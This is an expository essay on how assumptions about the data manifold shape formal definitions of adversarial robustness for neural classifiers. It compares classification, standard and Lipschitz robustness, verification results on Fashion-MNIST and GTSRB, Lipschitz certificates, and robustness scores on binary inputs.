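# How assumptions about the data manifold shape definitions of adversarial robustness for classifiers

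## What a robustness specification assumes about the data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone alters the input slightly. Many accurate networks lack it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of their choice, often with a minimal change. With images, the change may be too small to see, and people still recognise the original class.

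A robustness specification is a precise statement of how a classifier's output may change when its input changes slightly. Engineers need one before they can prove that a network is robust. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus on what counts as robustness and proposed writing every version as a set of choices: which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the original, and what change of behaviour counts as a failure. Each choice depends on an assumption about the data. If that assumption is false, the specification may be impossible to meet, or any classifier that meets it may be forced to make mistakes.

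### The standard requirement

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can be represented as a list of 784 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), or equivalently as a point in 784-dimensional space. A norm measures the size of a change to this list. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change in any single value. The two norms can rank changes differently. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm, while flipping one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both.

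The epsilon-ball around an input x contains all inputs within distance epsilon (ε) of x under the chosen norm. Work on verification commonly uses the ℓ∞ norm, as *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes, and the "balls" are then cubes. The standard requirement, for a training example x with label y and a classifier f, is

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) call this classification robustness in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. Of the four definitions they compare, only this one depends solely on which label scores highest. Some authors replace y with the classifier's own output at x. A classifier that labels every input "A" then satisfies the definition, so this version is useful only alongside a requirement of accuracy on the examples.

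Small changes can do a lot of damage partly because there are so many dimensions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual calculation, which treats the network's loss (a measure of its error) near x as a linear function of the pixels. An attacker who may shift every pixel by up to epsilon does best to shift each one by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by roughly epsilon times the sum of the pixels' sensitivities, and 784 tiny contributions can make a large total. Zhao treats the ball as a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker may do, and warns against reading it as a full theory of which images look alike.

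Verifiers, which are programs that either prove the requirement for a given network or find a counterexample, have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example task consisting of one classifier for MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), one input image, one value of epsilon and a time limit. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted region, because even a small enlargement of the region can turn a property that holds into one that fails. However, the task contains no information about the correct labels inside the region beyond the one the dataset supplies for the centre. The specification extends that label to every other point.

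### Where real inputs lie

Whether that extension is reasonable depends on how real inputs and their labels are spread through the space. The data distribution is the probability distribution that inputs and labels come from. For handwritten digits, it covers everything people might write, weighted by how often they write it. Its support is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur. This set is a tiny part of the whole space, since picking 784 grey values at random almost always produces static rather than a digit.

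According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a data manifold, a set of much lower dimension than the input space. For example, a sheet of paper has two dimensions, but a curve drawn on it has one, since a single number, the distance from the curve's start, fixes any position along it. If all real inputs lie on the curve, then the curve is the data manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines the codimension as d − k, where d is the dimension of the input space and k is that of the manifold, so the curve has codimension 2 − 1 = 1. A change that moves an input along the curve is on-manifold, and a change that moves it off the curve is off-manifold.

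A curve drawn on paper has codimension 1, so only one independent direction leads off it. If handwritten digits in 784-pixel images varied in 12 independent ways, their manifold would have codimension 784 − 12 = 772, with as many independent directions leading off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell regard high codimension as a key source of adversarial examples, because a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong just beside it. They therefore count a classifier as robust only if it is right on every input within ε of the manifold, a region they call the tube. Around the curve, the tube is a band of width 2ε.

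For real data, nobody can specify the manifold, and it is not obvious which set the word should refer to. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) lets the term mean, depending on the application, the inputs of one class, a set of inputs with related meaning, or some hidden structure that carries most of the data.

The true label of an input is the one an ideal judge would give it, and in practice the judge is usually a panel of people. The true class boundary is where the true label changes. The decision boundary is where the classifier's label changes, so it moves during training while the true class boundary stays fixed. Inputs that fall between the two boundaries are ordinary errors. Far off the manifold, an input may have no true label, since a panel shown pure static has no good answer.

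### The two assumptions

The standard requirement makes sense only if the true label stays the same throughout each epsilon-ball, a condition called label invariance. This condition is part of the usual account of adversarial examples, in which people still see the original class after the change. In geometric terms, Casadio and colleagues assume that the training examples lie away from any class boundary within the manifold. (They write "decision boundary", but their argument depends on the true class boundary.) They think this usually holds because most datasets give each input a single label rather than a spread of probabilities. That reason is weak, because an annotator may have given a doubtful image a single label only because they had to choose, and the label doesn't indicate how far away the nearest image of another class is. Casadio and colleagues themselves mention "uncertain" images,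 for which a small change ought to alter the class.

Engineers want a classifier to behave well on all real inputs and on inputs close to them. Because they do not know the shape of the data manifold, they instead require good behaviour on the union of the balls around the training examples. Verification has the same difficulty. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that the "relevant" balls have no formal characterisation, and that a common estimate is the set of balls around the inputs of a test set.

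If training examples lie 1 cm apart along a straight stretch of the curve and epsilon is 0.3 cm, each disc covers 0.6 cm of the curve and leaves a 0.4 cm gap before the next one. A classifier can then meet the requirement at every example and still mislabel every real input in the gaps. If epsilon is 0.5 cm, the discs cover the curve but do not fill the tube, because a point at distance epsilon from the curve lies in a disc only if an example is directly beside it.

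On real digits the gaps appear to be very large. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, show an MNIST test image of a 1, the training image nearest to it, and an adversarial example that their network classifies as an 8. The adversarial example is only 0.2 from the training image in the ℓ∞ norm, much closer than the test image. A verifier therefore cannot certify a ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image, because the ball would also include the adversarial example. They report that, overall, neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images. This is partly due to the network, since a more robust one would permit larger balls. But two images are already at ℓ∞ distance 1 if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other, so larger balls would probably still miss most new handwriting.

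Geng and colleagues call the practice "data as specification". A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), describes it as an "extremely overfitted" way of learning what a network should do. Their alternative records which neurons are active and which are inactive for nearly all training images of a digit, then requires the right label for every input that produces the same pattern. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images. This approach adds the assumption that the network has learned patterns that track the true classes, and it makes the protected region depend on the network being checked.

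### Two ways to fail on a number line

A toy problem shows what happens when label invariance fails. The inputs are single numbers, and there are two training examples, one of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. The true class boundary is at 0.3, so every number up to 0.3 belongs to A and every number above it belongs to B.

When epsilon is 0.2, the balls run from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1.2. The true label is constant within each ball, so a classifier that is correct everywhere meets the robustness requirement.

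If epsilon rises to 0.6, the ball around 0 reaches up to 0.6 and the ball around 1 reaches down to 0.4. Any number from 0.4 to 0.6 must then get label A because it is within 0.6 of 0, and label B because it is within 0.6 of 1. This requirement is contradictory, so no classifier can meet it. Casadio and colleagues warn that examples near a boundary may lead to such a "logically inconsistent specification".

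At epsilon 0.4 the contradiction disappears, but the requirement still has a less visible fault. The balls run from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so they do not touch, and a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 satisfies the requirement completely. That classifier labels 0.35 as A, although the true label is B. Every compliant classifier must make this mistake on all the numbers above 0.3 up to 0.4. This is an incorrect requirement, meaning that some classifier can satisfy it, but only by mislabelling inputs. A verifier would fail the perfect classifier and report 0.35 as the counterexample.

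How much an incorrect requirement matters depends on how often real inputs fall where it forces mistakes. If none fall between 0.3 and 0.4, the forced mistakes never occur in use. A contradictory requirement, however, can't be satisfied under any distribution. Even if the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is off-manifold, a classifier must still give each point in it one label, and either label violates the requirement.

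### The 2-epsilon rule

Contradictions are easy to find, because they depend only on the distances between examples. Take two examples x and z with different labels. Their epsilon-balls share a point exactly when

‖x − z‖ ≤ 2ε.

If some point p lies in both the ε-ball around x and the ε-ball around z, then x and z are at most 2ε apart by the triangle inequality. Conversely, if x and z are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is at most ε from each and so lies in both balls. Both directions hold for every norm, but the second requires the midpoint to be a possible input, which it may not be when inputs consist of words or of zeros and ones.

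The separation of a dataset is the smallest distance between examples of different classes. The standard requirement, imposed on the whole dataset, is contradictory exactly when the separation is at most 2ε. If the separation is larger, a classifier can meet the requirement by giving every point in each ε-ball the label of the example at its centre and labelling all other points arbitrarily, though a network may not be able to learn such a function. In the number line example, the separation is 1, so contradictions begin at ε = 0.5, where the balls meet at a single point. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 are never more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.5, every pair of images with different labels therefore conflicts, because a uniform grey image with all pixels at 0.5 lies in every ball.

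The rule does not prevent incorrect requirements. At epsilon 0.4, the number line example satisfies the rule because the separation of 1 is greater than 0.8, twice epsilon, but the requirement still gives 0.35 the wrong label. To avoid this error, epsilon would have to stay below 0.3, the distance from the example at 0 to the true class boundary. Anyone with the dataset can compute the separation, but finding the distance to the true class boundary takes human judgement about unlabelled inputs.

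Conflicts also set a lower bound on the error of every possible classifier. For problems with two classes, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) draws a graph with an edge between any two examples of different classes whose neighbourhoods intersect, and computes the lowest achievable loss from it. If a classifier outputs probabilities, those it gives the two classes at a shared point add up to at most 1, so its worst-case chance of being right, averaged over the two examples, is at most one half. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (2023) extends the method to more classes. With three equally likely examples from different classes, the minimum error is one half if their neighbourhoods overlap only in pairs, and two thirds if all three share a point. The first case never arises for ℓ∞ neighbourhoods, because they are cubes with parallel sides,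 and three such cubes always share a point if each pair overlaps.

When developers can't fully meet a robustness requirement, they compare classifiers by a score, such as the share of examples at which the requirement holds. A requirement is accuracy-conflicting if its score ranks a less accurate classifier above the true labelling. A developer who selects for that score loses accuracy but counts the change as an improvement in robustness.

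NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, while Casadio and colleagues cite evidence that it disappears as training sets grow. Both could be right about different cases. More data should help if a network has seen too few examples, but it will not help if the robustness requirement itself conflicts with accuracy. In that case, the score would rank the true labelling below a less accurate one even if we knew the entire distribution.

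## Four definitions of robustness compared on clothing images and traffic signs

Requiring the label to stay the same throughout each ball can be contradictory or incorrect. An obvious remedy is to leave the label out and limit how far the network's output may move. Casadio and colleagues examined this remedy by collecting four definitions of robustness implicit in existing training methods, working out which ones imply which, and testing small networks against them. They advise engineers to avoid the two definitions that mention the label, partly because, they argue, the other two make no assumptions about how the training data is distributed. That is true of the definitions alone, but not when the network must also be accurate.

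### The definitions and the training methods behind them

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let f(x) now stand for the list of scores at input x, and f_y(x) for the score of class y. Each definition requires a condition to hold for every x′ within distance ε of a training example x with label y.

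| Definition | Condition for every x′ in the ball | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | y has the highest score in f(x′) | Data augmentation |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x′) ≥ η | Training with logical constraints |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | Lipschitz training |

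The names are a trap. The usual fixed-label requirement is classification robustness, while "standard robustness" only limits the change in scores to δ.

In data augmentation, engineers add altered copies of the training examples and keep the labels unchanged. If they draw the copies from the epsilon-balls, they are aiming for classification robustness.

Adversarial training looks for the worst altered copy of each example instead of a random one. A search finds a point in the ball where the loss is high, and training then lowers the loss there. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the ball whenever it leaves. Casadio and colleagues read this as training for standard robustness, but it fits that definition only loosely, because the loss at x′ compares the network's output with the label y,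 not with f(x). Cross-entropy, the most common loss, equals −ln f_y(x′) at x′. If the worst loss in the ball is at most ln 2, about 0.69, then f_y(x′) is at least 0.5 everywhere in the ball, which is strong classification robustness with η = 0.5. Adversarial training therefore seems to rely on label invariance as much as data augmentation does.

Lipschitz robustness is named after Lipschitz continuity, the property that a function's output never changes by more than a constant L times the change in its input. Engineers can train for it by restricting the network's weights to limit how much each layer amplifies differences between inputs.

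DL2, a framework for training with logical constraints, translates a formula into an extra loss that grows as the network violates the formula. Training then minimises α times the ordinary loss plus β times the extra one. Classification robustness can't be translated this way because the top-scoring class changes in jumps, which leaves training no gradient to follow. Strong classification robustness exists to avoid this problem. It uses a threshold on one score, which does have a gradient, and DL2's developers set that threshold at 0.52.

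The two classification definitions use the label y, whereas standard and Lipschitz robustness only compare the network's outputs with one another. Casadio and colleagues consider leaving out y an advantage in training, because an extra loss that includes y also penalises a network that is stable but wrong. Such a loss mixes accuracy with robustness, which α and β are supposed to balance.

### Which definitions imply which

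Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. If x′ is in the ball, then ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lε.

The converse fails, because standard robustness allows the whole change δ to happen right next to x. For example, the square root function stays below 0.32 between 0 and 0.1, so it meets the standard condition at 0 with δ = 0.32. But its value at 0.0001 is 0.01, a hundred times the distance from 0, and this ratio grows without limit closer to 0, so no L is large enough. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, however, that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite L. The practical problem for these networks is that L may be enormous.

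Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because the true class then has more than half of the total and no other class can match it. At exactly 0.5, two classes could tie. Below 0.5, the implication can fail. With η = 0.4, the true class could meet the threshold with 0.42 while another class has 0.45, so the label would be wrong. The converse fails here too. Among ten classes, the true one has the highest score with 0.19 if each of the others has 0.09, but 0.19 is far below a threshold of 0.52.

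Neither pair of definitions implies the other. A network that gives every image the same scores has perfect standard and Lipschitz robustness, but it violates classification robustness at every example outside the one class it predicts. Conversely, a network may keep the right label throughout a ball while its confidence varies widely.

A link appears when the network is confident at x. Suppose that the true class leads every rival by more than 2δ, and that the distance between outputs is the largest change in any score. Under standard robustness the true class loses at most δ and each rival gains at most δ, so the label can't change. In the same way, Lipschitz robustness fixes the label at every distance below

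(lead of the top class) / 2L,

as long as that distance is within ε. If the top class has probability 0.85, its only rival has 0.15 and L is 2, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.7/4 = 0.175.

### A digit between 7 and 9

When a network is unsure about an image, it can count as robust under one definition but not under another. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this by imagining small changes to images of two handwritten digits. The first is clearly a 7, and their network assigns that class 85%. The second could be a 7 or a 9, and the network assigns 7 only 51%.

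| Probability of "7" before and after | Classification robustness | Standard robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 85% to 45% | Violated | Violated |
| 51% to 49% | Violated | Satisfied |
| 51% to 91% | Satisfied | Violated |

The table assumes a δ between 2 and 40 percentage points. The definitions agree on the clear 7. On the doubtful digit, a two-point drop in the network's confidence in 7 flips the label to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has hardly changed. A forty-point rise satisfies classification robustness because the label stays at 7, even though a tiny change to the image has made an uncertain prediction almost certain. Casadio and colleagues conclude that classification robustness produces both false alarms and missed alarms on uncertain images.

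Whether they are right depends on what a panel of people would say about the altered image. If the panel was evenly split before and after, their verdict is convincing in both cases. But if the change closes a small gap in the loop and turns the digit into an obvious 9, a fall from 51% to 49% is too small, and standard robustness forbids the larger fall that would be correct. If a small change instead removes the stroke that made people hesitate, the network's confidence should rise to 91%. So standard robustness also makes an assumption about the data, that the right level of confidence changes little within the ball. This assumption is more plausible for random speckle than for a change placed exactly where a 7 and a 9 differ.

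### What the verifier could prove

Casadio and colleagues ran their tests on two datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, such as shirts, coats and sneakers, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains photographs of road signs. The researchers used a reduced version with ten classes of 48 by 48 greyscale images, 12,660 for training and 4,170 for testing.

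They distinguish three ways to measure how well a network meets a definition. Constraint satisfaction is the share of examples for which a verifier proves that the condition holds throughout the ball. Constraint security is the share for which an attack such as PGD fails to find a violation. Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly chosen points in the balls at which the condition holds. Constraint accuracy was almost useless as a test. It was 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, even though the verifier could prove hardly anything about an ordinarily trained network.

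The verifier was a solver called Marabou. The networks used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For any given set of neurons passing values on, the network is a linear function and easy to check. With 30 neurons there are about a billion such sets, although a solver can rule out many of them together. The verified networks were therefore limited to one hidden layer of 30 neurons, compared with 100 in the experiments with attacks. Marabou could not handle softmax, so the final scores were raw numbers cut off at −100 and 100.

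Each network was trained either with the ordinary loss alone or with an added loss for one of the definitions. Classification robustness has no usable loss, so no network was trained for it directly. The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10, with distances in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which Marabou proved each property.

| Training | Fashion, classification | Fashion, standard | GTSRB, classification | GTSRB, standard |
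|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Lipschitz robustness itself scored 0% for all eight networks, including the two trained for it.

Lipschitz training produced the large effects in the table. It raised standard robustness from almost nothing to 100% and 97%, well above what training for standard robustness achieved. On clothing, it also reached 34% classification robustness, far more than any other method, and the logical relations between the definitions do not explain this result. Lipschitz training had little effect on accuracy. Among the 100-neuron networks, it lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.2% to 86.6% and raised it on traffic signs from 92.4% to 93.1%, whereas adversarial training lowered accuracy to 85.1% and 83.5%,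 respectively.

The evidence about strong classification robustness is much weaker. Casadio and colleagues say that training for it improves classification robustness, but the increases, from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothing and from 0.5% to 1.0% on signs, each amount to one image out of 200. The clamped scores may also have weakened the method. The proof that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness assumes that scores are probabilities. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to raw scores, a network could meet it by scoring the true class 10, even if it scored another class 20.

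The percentages for standard and Lipschitz robustness depend heavily on the choice of δ and L. Scores between −100 and 100 can differ by at most 200, so every network would pass at δ = 200, and only a network that is constant within the balls would pass at δ = 0. The experiment also tested standard robustness much less strictly. Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 implies standard robustness with δ = 1, but the standard test used δ = 10. This tenfold difference partly explains why the same network could score 100% on one test and 0% on the other. Some of the zeros may have another cause, since Casadio and colleagues describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou.

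Standard robustness also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a network's final scores by 1,000 changes no label and no result for classification robustness. But the scores now lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so no change can exceed 0.2, and the network passes the standard test at δ = 10 on any image. Lipschitz training tends to shrink scores, because that is an easy way to lower the penalty. A pass at δ = 10 is therefore informative only alongside the typical lead of the winning class, which Casadio and colleagues do not report. Their table gives 100% standard robustness but 34% classification robustness on the clothing images. If the true class had led by more than 20 on every image, 100% standard robustness would have guaranteed 100% classification robustness. So on many images the true class either led by 20 or less or did not lead at all, unless Marabou simply failed to finish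 those proofs.

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) later found the same sensitivity across a range of settings in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. They verified a small network that steers a simulated drone modelled on a gliding seed. The network outputs a number instead of a class, so only the label-free definitions apply. For one adversarially trained network and ε = 0.01, they could prove standard robustness at 0% of the training points when the output was allowed to move by up to 0.001, at 13.6% for 0.01, at 92.5% for 0.1 and at 100% for 1.

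The experiment also does not test the main objection to classification robustness, which concerns examples near a true class boundary. Neither dataset was chosen for having such examples. Some shirts and coats may well be hard to tell apart at 28 by 28 pixels, but Casadio and colleagues did not ask people to identify doubtful images, measure the separation between classes or look for contradictory pairs. They base their case against the two classification definitions on the argument about the digits and a further argument about data.

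### What the label-free definitions assume

The balls that stand in for the unknown data manifold extend beyond it, but stability outside the manifold does no harm. Limiting the change in scores is also reasonable across a class boundary, where the scores can pass gradually from one class to the other. But requiring a fixed label is reasonable only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball (label invariance). Casadio and colleagues therefore consider standard and Lipschitz robustness desirable everywhere, and the two classification definitions desirable only in places. They recommend avoiding the classification definitions and training for Lipschitz robustness in order to verify standard robustness.

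They are right that the label-free definitions can never be contradictory, because a constant network satisfies both of them for any ε, δ and L. But developers will also demand accuracy. Suppose that the scores are probabilities and that the network must give the correct class at least 0.9 at every training example. Take two images that are 0.1 apart, one of class A and one of class B. The score of A must be at least 0.9 at the first image. At the second, B has at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for A. The score of A thus falls by at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.1, and Lipschitz robustness allows a fall of at most 0.1 × L. Hence

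L ≥ 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

With separation s and required confidence a, the same reasoning gives L ≥ (2a − 1)/s. L = 10 barely satisfies this bound for the pair. If the images were 0.05 apart, 90% confidence would require L ≥ 16, so a specification that also set L = 10 would be contradictory.

The limit applies only inside the balls, so the bound depends on how far apart the images are relative to ε. If the second image lies in the ball around the first, the calculation holds. If the images are further apart than ε but no more than 2ε, both balls contain the midpoint, the score can change by at most L × s/2 on each half of the way, and the bound is the same. Beyond 2ε, the balls no longer meet and the requirement does not limit the gap between the scores. Standard robustness similarly needs δ ≥ 0.8 if one image lies in the other's ball, and δ ≥ 0.4 if the balls merely overlap. Conflicts therefore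 become possible at a separation of 2ε, the same distance at which classification robustness becomes contradictory.

There is still a difference, because a network can avoid the conflict by being less confident. With L = 2 and two images 0.1 apart, it can give the correct class up to 60% at both images and so label both correctly. Under classification robustness, lowering its confidence does not help. A confidence of 60% is sensible for two digits that people also find ambiguous, but it is a defect imposed by the specification when the images are close in pixel distance yet obvious to people.

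Applying these definitions to the true labelling shows what they assume about the data. Written as probabilities, the true labelling gives 1 to the true class and 0 to the rest, so its values jump by 1 at a true class boundary. For any δ below 1, it therefore satisfies standard robustness only if no boundary crosses the ball, which is label invariance. For Lipschitz robustness, a boundary inside the ball must be at least 1/L away from the example. In the number line example, the true class boundary is at 0.3, and the true labelling satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 at the training example at 0, because a change of 3 is permitted at that distance. If the boundary were at 0.05, the permitted change would be only 0.5 and the true labelling would fail. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid requiring label invariance only for classifiers whose confidence falls gradually near a boundary,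 and they suit the data only if the ideal confidence also falls slowly enough.

Lipschitz robustness also cannot guarantee the label beyond half the separation s, whatever the choice of L. In the two-class case, the lead at an example is 2a − 1, which is at most L × s. The label is guaranteed up to a distance of the lead divided by 2L, so that distance is at most s/2.

All four definitions also use balls around training examples as a proxy for the manifold. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that specifications should cover only inputs on the manifold, since no others should occur in normal operation. That paper shares several authors with the original study. Its argument is hard to reconcile with robustness to attack, because an attacker can leave the manifold, and most of each ball lies off it.

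### Lipschitz certificates in 2026

In the original experiment, Marabou could not verify Lipschitz robustness after training. Researchers have since made more progress by building networks whose Lipschitz constant L is known in advance. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants, so if each layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too. A single run of the network then gives the lead of the top class, which determines a certificate, a distance within which the label cannot change. In the ℓ2 norm, this distance is the lead divided by (√2 × L). Brau and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one photograph, on which an ordinary network's large lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 could certify a distance of about 0.24.

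The certificates still cover small distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, its best network labelled 92.7% of test images correctly. Its predictions were both correct and certified for 81.7% of images at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, about 0.14, and for 55.8% at three times that distance. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, predictions were correct for 57.0% of images, and both correct and certified at 0.14 for 41.2%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of size 0.14 is less than one step on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The balls in the clothing experiment contained changes of ℓ2 size up to 2.8, twenty times as large. A change of 0.14 is very unlikely to alter the true label, so label invariance is a safe assumption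 at that distance, but the guarantee is also modest.

These results count an image as a success if the network labels it correctly and provably keeps that label throughout the ball. This is classification robustness, the definition that Casadio and colleagues advised against. The field has adopted Lipschitz bounds to prove that networks meet this definition, not to replace it.

Brau and colleagues describe further limits. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong network gets certificates for its mistakes. Attention layers, the core of language models, have no finite L in their usual form, and no transformer has been certified at distances comparable to those of other image networks. The programs that issue certificates can also be faulty. A formal check of one found flaws that let a model pass as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of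 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Another common risk comes from estimating L with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified distance too large.

### Specification languages

Developers can also avoid confusing the definitions by writing the chosen one down once and using it everywhere. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* repeats that training for one kind of robustness need not produce another, so a developer who trains for one formula and verifies a different one may be wasting effort. Vehicle is a language for writing such a shared definition, and several of its developers worked on the original comparison. Its compiler turns one specification into a loss for training, queries for Marabou and definitions for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical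 proofs.

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, works through a specification for handwritten digits. The specification declares an image as a 28 by 28 grid of numbers between 0 and 1, leaves epsilon as a parameter, and requires the correct digit to score higher than every other digit under each permitted change. This is classification robustness again. The compiler produces nine queries per image, one for each incorrect digit, and reports the result for each image separately. The chapter leaves the other definitions as exercises and warns that some are infeasible, because Marabou allows a network to appear only once in a specification.

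Kessler and colleagues ran into this restriction with their drone. To compare two outputs, they had to join two copies of the network in one file. They also could not include the distance between the inputs in the formula, so they trained for Lipschitz robustness and verified a weaker property of the standard type. VNN-LIB 1.0, the common query language for verifiers, had a similar gap because it assumed a single network with a single input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it as the competition's standard format for specifications. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a successor that allows several networks and several uses of the same one. Developers can now at least state a comparison of two outputs in the shared format, though each solver must still add support for it.

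Vehicle's most advanced uses are in systems whose inputs are physical quantities. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects Vehicle to four theorem provers and proves that a simulated car with a neural controller never leaves the road in a crosswind. The proof requires the network to satisfy one inequality whenever both of its position readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The paper also proves that a medical device with a neural controller is safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug delivery system, uses a single Vehicle specification for different patients by passing in each patient's fixed details as parameters.

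In the car example, an engineer can state the relevant inputs as a range of positions, so the specification needs neither training examples nor balls around them, but nobody can write down such a range for photographs of coats. Vehicle can load a dataset and place a ball around every image, and its compiler can check that each image has the right dimensions. The developer still has to decide whether the true label stays the same inside each ball.

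## Binary inputs, where the true labelling fails the robustness test

When the inputs are strings of bits, a researcher can choose the rule that sets the true labels and check every altered input against it, whereas a developer working with photographs has to guess whether the true label changes inside a ball. In some of these binary problems, the correct classifier gets a worse robustness score than one that gives every input the same label.

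Suppose that each input is a string of n bits and that all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. An adversary may flip up to ρ bits, so ρ plays the role of epsilon, and the ball around a string contains every string within Hamming distance ρ. When n = 100 and ρ = 1, each ball contains 101 strings, the original and 100 altered copies.

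Since every string can occur, the data manifold is the whole input space, and every changed string is still on it. Flipping one bit at a time can turn any "yes" string into any "no" string, and the true label must change at one of those flips. The separation between the classes is therefore 1, the smallest possible distance. No classifier can meet the usual fixed-label requirement on every string, even for one flip, so developers can only compare classifiers by their scores.

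### Two ways to count a failure

Let c(x) be the true label of x and h(x) the label that the classifier gives it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two scores. Each is the probability that a randomly drawn string x fails, and they differ in what counts as failing:

- Constant-in-the-ball risk: x fails if some z in its ball has h(z) ≠ c(x).
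- Exact-in-the-ball risk: x fails if some z in its ball has h(z) ≠ c(z).

Constant-in-the-ball risk turns the usual requirement into a score by comparing the classifier's label for each altered input with the true label of the original. Exact-in-the-ball risk uses the altered input's own true label instead. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call these scores corrupted-instance and error-region risk, while Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, use the terms "stability" and "true-label" robustness.

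### Three bits that must all be on

Suppose an application is complete if three documents are on file, and bits 1, 2 and 3 record whether each one is there. The true rule outputs yes when all three bits are on. Rules of this form are called monotone conjunctions. The other bits don't matter, so there are eight equally likely patterns to check. The table compares the true rule with a classifier that always outputs no, when the adversary may flip one bit.

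| First three bits | True label | True rule | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Yes | Fails, since a flip gives "no" | Fails |
| 110, 101, 011 | No | Fails, since a flip gives "yes" | Passes |
| 100, 010, 001, 000 | No | Passes | Passes |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | | 4/8 | 1/8 |

The always-no classifier has the lower risk, even though it is wrong on 1/8 of unaltered inputs and the true rule is wrong on none. The requirement is therefore accuracy-conflicting. A developer who selected for this score would choose the always-no classifier, which rejects every complete application.

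Every classifier fails the robustness test on at least 1/8 of the strings. If two strings start with 111 and 110 but are otherwise identical, they have different true labels and lie in each other's balls, so a classifier cannot pass on both. At least one string therefore fails in every group of eight that share all bits after the third.

If the rule requires k bits to be on, it fails on the pattern with all k bits on and on the k patterns with exactly one bit off. With one flip, its risk is therefore

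(k + 1)/2ᵏ, compared with 1/2ᵏ for the always-no classifier.

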